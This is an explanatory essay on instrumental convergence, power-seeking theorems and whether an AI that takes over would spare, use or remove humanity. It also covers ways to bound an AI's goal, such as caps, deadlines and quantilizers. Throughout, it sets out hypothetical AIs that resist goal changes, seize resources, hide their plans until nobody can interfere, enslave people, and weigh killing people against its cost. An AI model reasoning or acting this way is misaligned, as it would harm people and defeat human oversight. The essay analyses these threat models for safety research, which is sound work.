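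Thorstad's last objection is that facts about relabelled goals don't predict what a given agent will do. An agent at a similar junction that values shutdown at 3, the states in one room at 2 and those in the other at 1 will shut itself down. Most relabellings of its values would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. The relabellings matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them instead. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think it was mere luck that these values weren't swapped. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of relabellings that favour crime, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one.

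This objection is strongest against predictions about a single, carefully trained system, and weaker when training doesn't determine which goals an AI will have in a new situation, the case Krakovna and Kramar examine. Even then, counting goals gives a probability only if training is about equally likely to produce each remaining goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice.

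Thorstad's point also applies when the goal is known. Physics determines what an entropy minimiser would do to the Sun, and we learn nothing more from how agents with relabelled versions of its goal behave.

### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants that an AI's desires might be random and asks what would follow. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

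Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each possible world a random number for how well it would satisfy her. The numbers are independent of one another, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. When Sia has n options, Gallow counts an option as a convergent means if her chance of choosing it is above 1/n. This is a low bar, since an 11% chance would be enough with ten options.

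For any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, because every set of desires that favours one has a mirror image that favours the other. With three or more options, some biases appear. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. Gallow measures this by

$$\lVert p \rVert = \sqrt{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots},$$

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds that the act might bring about. The measure is 1 for a certain result and falls as the possibilities spread out.

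Suppose Sia can have one world for certain, toss a coin between two others, or draw lots among three more. These acts have measures of 1, 0.71 and 0.58, and her chances of choosing them are 37.5%, 32.4% and 30.1%. An average of several random values tends to be middling, so the lottery among three worlds is less likely than the other acts to be either the best option or the worst.

Sia is also biased towards acts that give her more choices later. If she can take a prize on any one of ten days, and her desires for the prizes are random, she will pass up the first day's prize nine times out of ten. Unlike a bias towards survival, this bias can lead her to risk death. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia who commits to a complete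 plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

Her third bias is towards keeping her desires. If she keeps them, she can choose later between two prizes, but if she changes them, she is certain to take one particular prize. She is comparing the better of two random values with a single one, so she keeps her desires two times out of three. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals, because dropping a goal isn't a failure to pursue a goal the agent still has. Gallow's result still holds if Sia judges the change by the desires she has when she decides, as an expected-utility maximiser would.

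Gallow finds no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list: survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Hoarding resources would only delay someone who wants a quart of milk as soon as possible. Sia might even leave more to chance by improving her own mind, because she can't predict what a cleverer version of herself would choose.

Gallow doubts that a bias against chance would give Sia a reason to get rid of people, even though people are hard to predict. A world without them may not be more predictable, and trying to eliminate them could turn out in many ways, depending on how they responded. A made-up example shows how much the predictability of removal matters. Suppose leaving people alone and containing them would each lead to one of a hundred equally likely futures, while removing them would lead to one particular future with probability 0.9 and otherwise to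 one of ten others. Removal would then be the best of the three options for about 47.5% of random desires. If removal also led to a hundred equally likely futures, the figure would be a third.

Under Gallow's assumptions, the first figure could never exceed 50%, however predictable removal was, because Sia is always as likely to prefer any one alternative to removal as the reverse. This bias is much weaker than the incentive of the agents in Butterflies and TwoRoom, which earned reward directly for making their worlds less surprising.

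In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions a different step. Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's argument from two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent could have. It follows that such an agent almost always has an instrumental reason to acquire them.

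The argument depends on what "promote" means. Putting up an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. Sharadin considers accounts on which promoting a goal means making it more probable, and accounts based on how well an action fits the goal. He concludes that both kinds undermine the second premise. The probabilistic kind needs a baseline for comparison. Owning every roof in the city would make someone more likely to stay dry than standing in the rain would, but hardly more likely than using a sound umbrella would.

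Sharadin's criticism seems stronger against claims about an AI's reasons than against predictions of its behaviour. An expected-utility maximiser compares whole plans and would buy the roofs if that plan scored highest, whether or not buying them counted as promoting its goal. Sharadin also observes that Kant used similar reasoning to reach a friendlier conclusion. Whatever their goals, people with limited abilities sometimes need help, so they have a reason to want a world in which people help one another.

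### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the original idea contains some truth that the earlier theorems captured too narrowly. Those theorems assume rewards that add up over time, and some also assume a special environment, such as the one in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, where an agent allocates resources between regions. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of finitely many final outcomes, and its utility depends only on that outcome.

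Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney assumes that a random goal is no more likely to favour one outcome than another, could be any utility function, and isn't indifferent to everything. He calls power weakly convergent if an agent with a random goal is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to.

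"A wider range" can mean several things, and Tarsney examines four.

| Kind of power | When one position gives more power than another | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other does, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | It extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It would meet the test for inclusion after some relabelling of the outcomes | Weak |
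| Permuted interiority | It would meet the test for interiority after some relabelling of the outcomes | Strict |

Survival usually gives an agent more power in the sense of inclusion, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Money, energy or computing power may give an agent interiority if they make it better at achieving anything it might want.

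Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent because an extra option may appeal only to agents that would have chosen that position anyway. In Tarsney's example, one path gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and one that favours B even more, with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second path offers more choice, but only agents that prefer B to A take it. Those that prefer A to B take the first, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference.

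Gallow objected that free power is useful only in the trivial way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results also predict what agents will give up to gain power. If one position gives more power than another, in the sense of interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

But in practice, most choices open some possibilities and close others, so these definitions often can't rank them. Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions and still be a convergent goal. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the other, it can raise one outcome to probability 1/2 and get each of the other three with probability 1/6.

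An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on which kind is more common. An AI that wants one unusual monument is hard to please and needs the power to make a particular thing happen, while an AI that would accept anything except one disaster needs only the power to prevent it.

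The problem of ranking mostly disappears near absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could get its favourite, so no position could be better for it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Whether an agent would seek such power depends, as with removing people to protect the monument, on the chance of success and on how well the agent could do without it. Tarsney thinks the theory would predict much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking it is very risky.

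Tarsney distinguishes power from power over others. If everyone in a group ordering pizza would go along with anyone's suggestion, each member has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. If people might undo the outcome an AI wants, they and the AI are in a contest over that outcome, though not necessarily over anything else.

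### End states and whole histories

An AI that cares only about the final state of the universe resembles the patient robot at the junction, since neither gives any weight to what happens along the way. Tegmark pointed out that the vast majority of possible particle arrangements contain no people. If an AI could reach and maintain any arrangement, and its goal ranked them at random, the top-ranked one would almost certainly contain no people. The theorems about power rely on the same kind of counting, but their implications are less direct.

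It also has the same weakness that Dreamland exposed. As Flint noted, nearly all arrangements are at or near maximum entropy, so most of them look like the same thin gas. Suppose there are 1,000 end states, of which 10 contain people and 900 are this gas with its atoms in different places. If each state counts separately, the end state ranked highest contains no people for 99% of random goals. If the 900 count as one, the figure is about 90%. Counting all lifeless worlds as one state and distinguishing many ways for people to live could bring it below half. The mathematics doesn't determine which level of detail to use, and the same problem arose in defining entropy.

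Counting whole histories can give a different answer. A reader of Gallow's online draft imagined an AI that could either make small changes to the world straight away or first gain intelligence, technology or resources to have more control later. The reader thought the vast majority of random goals would favour gaining control first. Gallow replied that plans to gain control first are more numerous but also less predictable, which creates two opposing biases, and that he had no idea which would be stronger. The reader then suggested a version meant to avoid both biases, in which better technology makes each change ten times as large but leaves the number of available actions the same.

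In a simpler version, the answer depends on what the goal ranks. A machine starts at zero on a line and has 100 steps. On the first, it either fetches a tool or waits. On each of the other 99, it stays put or moves left or right, by 1 centimetre without the tool or 10 with it. Suppose its goal is to finish at a particular mark, with marks every 10 centimetres up to 990 centimetres away in either direction. Without the tool it can't reach 180 of the 199 marks, so about 90% of these goals favour fetching it.

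If the goal instead ranks every complete sequence of moves at random, the tool's greater reach no longer matters. Fetching the tool leads to 3<sup>99</sup> sequences, and so does waiting, so the top-ranked sequence is equally likely to start with either move. But if the machine could also shut itself down on the first step, that would lead to only one sequence, so nearly every random goal would still favour staying on.

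The goal of keeping entropy low over all time also scores whole histories, but it gives similar scores to histories with similar entropy rather than scoring them at random. An AI with that goal would therefore still value greater reach, as the machine does when it has a mark to get to.

The share of histories in which people survive depends on how many options an AI has while they are around. Suppose an AI can remove people at the start of any of ten years or never, cannot bring them back, and faces no danger from them. If it has the same number of other options each year with or without people, they survive in the top history of a random ranking only one time in 11. If their presence doubles the number of these other options each year, the chance rises to about half, and if it multiplies that number by ten, to about 90%.

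## Whether people would be removed, used or spared

Counting random goals leaves out the resources an AI would use to get rid of people and what it would give up by keeping them. We can roughly estimate both. An AI with plans for the whole universe would need only a tiny fraction of its resources to keep people alive, but writers on AI risk disagree about whether it would have any reason to give up even that much.

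### Four routes to harm

An AI might want the matter and energy in people and their surroundings. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts the chemical energy in living matter at about 10<sup>8</sup> joules per square metre of land, as much as ten days of sunlight provides. The total for all the world's land is about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules, which the Sun emits in 40 microseconds. All human bodies together hold only about as much energy as sunlight brings to Earth in half a minute, so the AI would want the land people live on far more than the people.

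People could also be a threat, as they were to the AI that guarded the monument.

People too weak to harm the AI themselves might still build a second AI that could. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that people who have just made one superintelligence could make another. The first AI might find it easier to take people apart than to protect everything it builds from whatever they make next. In online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a rival could force the AI to divide the universe's resources. Because the AI doesn't control when people will finish building a rival, it might act before it is ready.

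Finally, people might die as a side effect of a large project. The book's online chapter *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* points out that factories would help an AI calculate digits of pi, fill the universe with diamonds or guard its reward button. Factories produce waste and heat regardless of what they make. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, lists boiling the oceans as one way an AI's industry might kill everyone.

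| Route | Far-future goals that open it | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Matter and energy | Storing usable energy, keeping entropy low, making as much of something as possible, placing every particle | Extraction that costs more than it yields |
| Threat | Holding an outcome that people could undo | Defences that people can't break |
| Makers of rivals | Any goal that a second powerful AI could thwart | Control over advanced computing |
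| Bystanders | Any goal that rewards fast or very large building near Earth | Moving the work into space and leaving Earth its light |

An AI that wanted only heat death at the end of time, or a monument reduced to dust, would have no reason to take any of these routes. If it had most other goals, people could only partly protect themselves. If they surrendered completely and gave up computers, they would no longer threaten the AI or build rivals to it. But they would still occupy land it could use and live next to its factories.

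### A universe divided into regions

Some writers, including the physicist Frank Tipler, have expected powerful AIs to leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to test this. It works as follows:

1. The universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state.
2. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it places in a region determine which actions it can take there.
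3. An action can change the region's state, and it can use up resources or produce new ones.
4. When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states.

$$U = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

Resources can be energy, matter, machines or know-how. The model can also represent space travel by making a distant region unreachable until the agent has a ship. An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same value.

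The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that may need resources to start but never uses them up, and that yields something new. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later generate at least that much. The formal definition is stricter than the example, because no single action may use anything up.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in the region where people live. Suppose also that some plan for the other regions would score higher there than anything the agent can achieve without taking resources from the people's region. If actions in the people's region can supply what the plan needs while using only resources the plan leaves free (a "cheap lunch"), then every optimal strategy takes new resources from that region.

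The proof is that the agent can carry out b and the cheap lunch together, and nothing that happens in h changes its score. A strategy that takes nothing from h can't get more than u elsewhere, so it does worse than the two combined.

The result survives some concern for people. If the state of h can change the agent's score by at most Δu<sub>h</sub>, the agent still takes resources from h whenever

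$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_h.$$

The paper illustrates this with a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its score is the final number of 1s, weighted by region.

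Suppose people live in a region of four cells that reads 0110, and the agent gives no weight to those cells. The rest of the universe has 400 cells, all 0. If the agent leaves the people alone, it burns 200 cells elsewhere to turn the other 200 into 1s, and scores 200. If it also burns the people's four cells, it scores 202. Every optimal strategy therefore burns all four. The gain would still be 2 if the rest of the universe were a trillion times larger, though it would be a far smaller share of the total.

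Small changes to the example show when the agent would leave the region alone. If people defended it and getting in took six units of energy, burning their cells would reduce the score to 199. If every cell elsewhere were already a 1, the agent would have no use for more energy and no reason to prefer either course. If the agent added 3 points if the region stayed exactly as it was, sparing the people would score 203.

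Caring about the people's region doesn't protect them if the agent values the wrong thing there. Suppose the agent cares about that region more than the rest, but only because each 1 there is worth two points. It then turns 0110 into 1111. If the people's lives depended on the original pattern, they would be no better off than if the agent were indifferent.

In the theorem, "taking new resources" from a region could mean stripping it bare, picking an apple or buying steel, so the theorem does not prove that the agent would do the first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade with people as long as trade brought in more than force. They expect a much more powerful agent to gain more by rearranging the region, perhaps by covering it with robotic laboratories.

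The model also covers only the first route to harm. People in it never act, so they can't attack the agent or build a rival. The agent's actions in one region don't affect any other region, so nobody is killed as a side effect. The agent also understands the universe perfectly and cannot break down.

### Not being optimal

Tegmark argued that because people aren't the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem, an AI with an exactly defined goal could do better by eliminating us. The premise is plausible, but a pebble on the seabed isn't an optimal solution to anything either, and hardly anyone would send a submarine to replace it. The AI's net gain from removing people is

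$$G - C - L,$$

where G is what it could do with their matter, energy and space, C is the cost of getting them, and L is the value of anything people would otherwise have gone on providing. Tegmark's premise implies at most that G is above zero. His conclusion needs G to be larger than C and L together.

An AI might harvest the biosphere even if there are richer resources elsewhere. Soares points out that an AI that can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere doesn't have to choose between them. It only has to consider whether the biosphere yields more energy than harvesting it takes. People already farm and mine at a profit, so C might be low for an AI that had machines on Earth and faced no resistance.

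Resistance changes the result. If an AI expects to control 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> stars, a figure explained below, and a war with humanity adds one in a million to its chance of losing everything, the expected loss is 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> stars. The gain is far smaller, because Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass. If Earth's material were the only motive, the war would be worthwhile only if it added less than about 10<sup>−26</sup> to the chance of losing everything.

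Leaving people alone has risks too, as the monument example showed. An AI with such large ambitions would therefore care much more about which course was safer than about what it could make out of us. Tegmark's inference holds for an AI so secure that C is practically zero, but it doesn't cover how the AI became so secure.

### The price of leaving Earth alone

If the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, Earth would go dark unless it left a gap. From the Sun, Earth covers this fraction of the sky:

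$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{(6.4 \times 10^6)^2}{4\,(1.5 \times 10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10},$$

where R is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, both in metres. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the same figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People alone would need much less. Yudkowsky notes that 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or two parts in 10<sup>15</sup> of the Sun's output. At that rate the Sun emits enough energy in about a minute to run them all for a billion years, though growing their food would take more.

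The Sun is also only one star. *Eternity in six hours*, by Armstrong and Sandberg, found that a civilisation could start spreading across the entire reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and material. It estimated that probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, and 4.13 billion at 99% of it. With 100 billion stars in each galaxy, the faster probes could reach about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> stars. If all of these resembled the Sun, the sunlight reaching Earth would be about one part in 10<sup>30</sup> of their total output.

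The AI would lose much more by delaying than by giving up sunlight. The expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach, and the farthest a probe launched now could get is about 16.5 billion light years. Waiting a year shortens that range by about one part in 16.5 billion. The number of galaxies within range grows with the cube of the distance, so a year's delay loses three times that fraction, or 1.8 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of everything the AI could have reached. This is about 2,400 stars for every second of delay.

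| What the AI gives up | Cost in stars | Share of all reachable stars |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to run 8 billion human bodies | 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−36</sup> |
| All of Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 10<sup>−30</sup> |
| One second of delay | 2,400 | 6 × 10<sup>−18</sup> |
| One month of delay | 6 billion | 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> |
| One year of delay | 74 billion | 1.8 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |

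How much the AI would lose by sparing people therefore depends on how much doing so would slow it down. Armstrong and Sandberg's launches need about six hours of the Sun's output, and leaving a gap in the collectors for sunlight to reach Earth would add ten microseconds to the collection time. The material for the collectors needn't come from Earth. They proposed taking Mercury apart, which they calculated would take 31 years. In a talk on the same subject, Armstrong assumed that half the planet's mass would be usable, enough for a shell about half a millimetre thick at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

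The early stages are harder on people, because the AI would probably start with factories on Earth. World energy use could grow about sixtyfold before the waste heat equalled 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. An AI that wanted to keep the planet habitable would have to move its growth into space at around that point, even if building on the ground were faster.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed in a comment on Soares's essay that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by more like a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The calculation above gives a similar figure. If the AI were willing to wreck the planet, it could keep people alive in shelters and give up even less.

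An AI with a smaller reach would give up a larger share of its resources by sparing people. If it could affect only Earth and had to minimise entropy by 2100, the sunlight it left for people would be much of the energy available to it. An impatient AI, one that heavily discounts the future, would also give up more, because it loses a lot by waiting even a month. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience would make an AI less interested in taking over and more willing to accept a deal.

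Competition between AIs could do the most to increase what an AI loses by sparing people. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and they will eventually divide the universe in proportion to their strength. If one of them pauses for a month to protect Earth, its share drops from a half to a third. The delay barely reduces what the two get in total, but the AI that paused loses a sixth of the universe. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs could solve this problem by agreeing to protect Earth, if each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

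### Whether the AI would pay

An AI that gains nothing by sparing Earth would not give up even one part in 10<sup>30</sup> of its resources to do so. Yudkowsky compares Earth's sunlight to a gift of $77.18 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault, because Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77.18 is of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford the gift, but he doesn't send $77.18 to everyone who would like it. Similarly, the Solar System is so large that an AI would lose little by sparing Earth, but that doesn't give it a reason to.

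People might hope to trade with the AI for the sunlight they need. Yudkowsky considers the standard argument that trade benefits both sides, even when one side is better at everything. In his example, two countries each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, the more productive country needs 26 hours of labour and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

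The calculation assumes that both countries will survive, so it leaves out conquest. If the stronger country could save two hours by seizing the other's bakeries, it would gain more than it would from trade. Similarly, for an AI to gain more from trading with people than from taking their sunlight, people would have to produce more with that sunlight than the AI could. Soares compares us to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like having them around.

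Christiano objects that an AI might slightly prefer to keep people around. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. With so little to gain, even a faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh the extra resources. He puts a trillionth of the world's income at about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on things like protecting nature. Christiano doesn't know of any convincing account of AI psychology that rules out a similar small concern for the civilisation that made the AI.

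Soares replied that he had meant only to explain why a completely indifferent AI would kill people. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it would build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals. The two therefore disagree less about what an indifferent AI would do than about how often an AI would care a little and whether it would care about people as they are.

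It also matters what "slight" means. One reader of Greenblatt's notes on the forum LessWrong imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper likes apples but will never buy one while peaches are available. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, and still give up the people for one more galaxy of computers. Greenblatt answered that he instead meant a willingness to devote some small fraction of one's resources to others, however large those resources turn out to be.

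The estimates above show that this distinction makes a large difference, even between AIs that most people would probably describe as caring about us a little. An AI that valued humanity's survival as much as a million stars would leave Earth its sunlight, but it would accept a delay of only about seven minutes. An AI willing to give up a billionth of everything it could reach would accept a delay of several years.

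Greenblatt concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare people out of concern for them, because it would have no reason to favour whoever was using the matter first. This is a serious concession here, because minimal entropy and one fixed final outcome are both goals of this kind. Christiano's argument is more promising for an AI whose values come from a messy training process and include several things besides its main goal.

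Trade with someone other than humanity could give even a single-minded AI a reason to spare people. It might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping people alive. Some writers also put hope in acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because they expect the other to do the same. Christiano suggests that a civilisation that kept control of its own AIs might simulate ones that wrongly believed they had taken over, then give resources to those that treated people kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind.

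These ideas depend on someone caring enough about humanity to trade for it, and on the AI believing the ideas in time. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he regards the more elaborate kinds of acausal trade as confused. Another reader of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that some buyers might want a thriving human civilisation, while others might want a perfectly preserved copy of humanity in storage, which would take fewer resources to keep and be easier to sell.

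Estimates of how likely this is vary widely, and none of the figures here comes from data. Greenblatt gave about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive, from either source, to keep people alive. A reader of the Redwood version gave 1% to concern from the AI's own preferences, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5% to 10% to the various dealings with aliens.

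The danger from rivals complicates the argument because it gives an AI a positive reason to act against people. Soares expects killing them to be much easier than watching all of them well enough to stop every secret attempt to build a competitor. Another participant in the discussion replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with that person's body. This reply is persuasive for a mature AI with a vast industry. A new AI without such an industry couldn't provide the guards, and a rival would be most dangerous to it at that stage.

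Yudkowsky is right that the size of the universe doesn't by itself protect people. Christiano and Greenblatt are also right that it greatly reduces how much an AI would need to care about people to spare them, provided its concern grows with its resources. We can't settle whether a real AI would have that sort of concern from astronomy or economics, because it depends on how the AI acquired its values.

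### How long people would stay useful

At first, an AI would probably need people to keep it running. Neyer made this argument in reply to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose agent can't break down and so can safely strip the resources from any region it doesn't care about.

Neyer argues that people are hard to replace because they repair themselves, reproduce, run on about 90 watts and are made of common materials. One person can also do different jobs, such as unplugging a cable and correcting a program. Donald Hobson replied that people also take years to train, need shielding from radiation, and cause trouble when treated badly.

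Hobson also thought that crops capture sunlight about a tenth as efficiently as solar panels. If so, a field that grows enough food for one 100-watt person could power a one-kilowatt machine. Once an AI had robots that could do a person's work for less than a kilowatt, it would get more work from the field by covering it with panels. Neyer would answer that robots need scarcer materials and someone to repair them, so people might remain the better choice for longer than the energy comparison suggests.

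The AI would have good reason to shorten this period. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it hiring people for small, unsuspicious tasks until it has its own factories and supply chains, and hiding what it is doing until nobody can interfere. Neyer suggests watching for a warning sign, a sealed data centre that can repair everything inside it. In 2022 he judged that this was still far off.

Even if an AI found people useful, it might not treat them well. Richard Ngo pointed out that many rulers have met their need for cheap labour by enslaving people. Neyer thought an AI would struggle to do this without a single world government, because people in free countries would keep attacking its hardware. An AI that depended on human work would still have a reason to want such a government, and little reason to care whether its workers were happy.

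### Extinction and loss of control

Nearly everyone in this dispute expects people to lose control of the future if an AI with other goals takes over. They disagree mainly about how many people would survive. Greenblatt defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, against their developers' intentions and without keeping to a deal with humans. He estimated that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction, and he expected about half of the people then alive to die. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into very different people.

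Greenblatt attributed most of his estimate of extinction to the AI's industrial expansion, which he gave a 15% chance of killing everyone. He gave 4% to AIs that actively wanted to kill or alter people. If industry didn't kill everyone, he gave a further 5% to the takeover itself, since a weak AI might need to kill people to win. He later became somewhat more pessimistic about industry, and put the chance that it would kill more than half of humanity, or do something as bad to them, at about 35%.

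Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of causing billions of deaths. Both he and Greenblatt stress that a takeover would be a disaster even if most people survived. Soares doesn't rule out humanity being left with a small future on a spare asteroid, but he considers this unimportant next to the loss of everything else people might have done in the universe.

The far-future goals discussed so far lead to loss of control more often than to extinction. An AI with a monument to protect might permanently restrict people's technology but otherwise let them live as they liked, for as long as it considered the restrictions safe. An AI that wanted to save usable energy would have to stop people from using it on a large scale, but keeping 8 billion people alive would hardly affect its reserves.

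An AI that had to place every particle in the universe by a certain date might not need to disturb people until late in its work. It would gain nothing by placing their atoms early, and would then have to hold them there. People could live under its control for a very long time before it needed the matter in their bodies.

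## Ways to bound a goal, and where each one fails

An AI could keep 8 billion people alive with a tiny share of its resources, but if its goal is open-ended and leaves them out, it has no reason to use even that much. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give an AI a bounded goal, one limited in amount, time, place or effort, and have tested some of these on small agents and language models. Each limit removes one reason an AI might have to act against people, but most leave another in place.

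### Caps and "good enough"

The simplest limit is a cap on the score. If an AI has made n paperclips and its owner wants N, its utility function could be

$$U = \min(n, N).$$

Clips beyond N add nothing to the AI's score, which removes one reason to turn planets into factories. But the cap doesn't limit how many clips the AI makes, and a cautious AI will make more than N to be surer of reaching it. Suppose N is a million and one clip in a thousand is too flawed to count. An AI that makes exactly a million clips can expect 999,000 good ones, while one that makes 1,002,000 is almost certain to reach the cap.

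A rule that gave 1 for exactly N clips and 0 for anything else would prevent the surplus, but it would lead to the endless checking of Bostrom's AI with 32 clips. Bostrom attaches a condition to that example, which is that acquiring more resources has no relevant cost to the AI. An obvious repair is to charge for them:

$$U = \min(n, N) - c \times \text{resources used}.$$

Suppose the AI has made its million clips but sees one chance in a billion that its sensors are faulty and there are no clips. Removing that doubt is worth a thousandth of a clip, so the AI skips the check if checking would lose it more than that.

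The repair works only if the designers can measure resources in a way the AI can't get around. If they meter only the AI's own factory, the AI can persuade a neighbour to do the checking for free. A cap also doesn't stop the AI from having a reason to resist people who plan to close the factory after half a million clips, whether it wants a million clips or a trillion.

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold, rather than looking for the best plan. If the owner sets the threshold at 900,000 clips, renting a small factory and seizing every steelworks on Earth are both acceptable, and the satisficer's choice may depend on which plan it thinks of first. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that it might turn itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser would easily reach the threshold. Defenders can add a second rule for choosing among acceptable plans, such as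 taking the one that disturbs the world least, but then safety depends on that rule.

### Limits of time and place

A designer could instead make the goal count only what happens before a certain date or inside a certain area. For example, an AI that has to protect the paintings in one museum until the end of the year has no use for a plan to take over the world in ten years.

But the limit covers only what the AI values, so the AI can still use things outside it. It could block the surrounding streets, or hire guards with a loan that falls due on 1 January. Likewise, Bostrom's AI that cared only about its home planet would gather resources from other stars. An AI can also dump unwanted things outside the limit, so one that had to lower the entropy of Earth alone could export entropy to space.

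Deadlines seem to help more than boundaries. In the monument example, people had only about a one-in-10,000 chance of undoing the outcome within a century, so an attack would be worthwhile only if it was even less likely to fail. This protection disappears if people are likely to interfere before the deadline, as the chess robot's owner was. A short deadline also made Thompson's zinc-seeking AI more dangerous.

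We could make the deadlines very short and give the AI a new task each day. The danger would then come from whatever it left running. If the museum's AI writes a program to watch the doors and gives it no end date, the program will still be watching them in January.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

Another approach keeps the goal unchanged and restricts how the AI chooses its actions. Jessica Taylor's version is the quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and, as a maximiser, doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

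A quantilizer starts from ordinary behaviour, such as the trading plans of human professionals, where P(a) is the probability that a professional would choose plan a. It then goes through three steps:

1. It ranks the plans by expected profit.
2. It keeps the best ones, down to the point where their probabilities add up to a fraction q.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often professionals choose it.

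The plans it keeps become at most 1/q times as likely as before, and the others drop to zero. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's own probability of choosing a, then Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every plan. For any harm that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,\text{harm}(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,\text{harm}(a),$$

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary level.

Suppose one ordinary plan in a billion would crash the market and do a trillion dollars of damage, and the rest are harmless. An ordinary plan then has an expected harm of $1,000. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $100,000, and its chance of causing the crash is at most one in ten million. If the most profitable plan was one that crashed the market, a maximiser would choose it every time.

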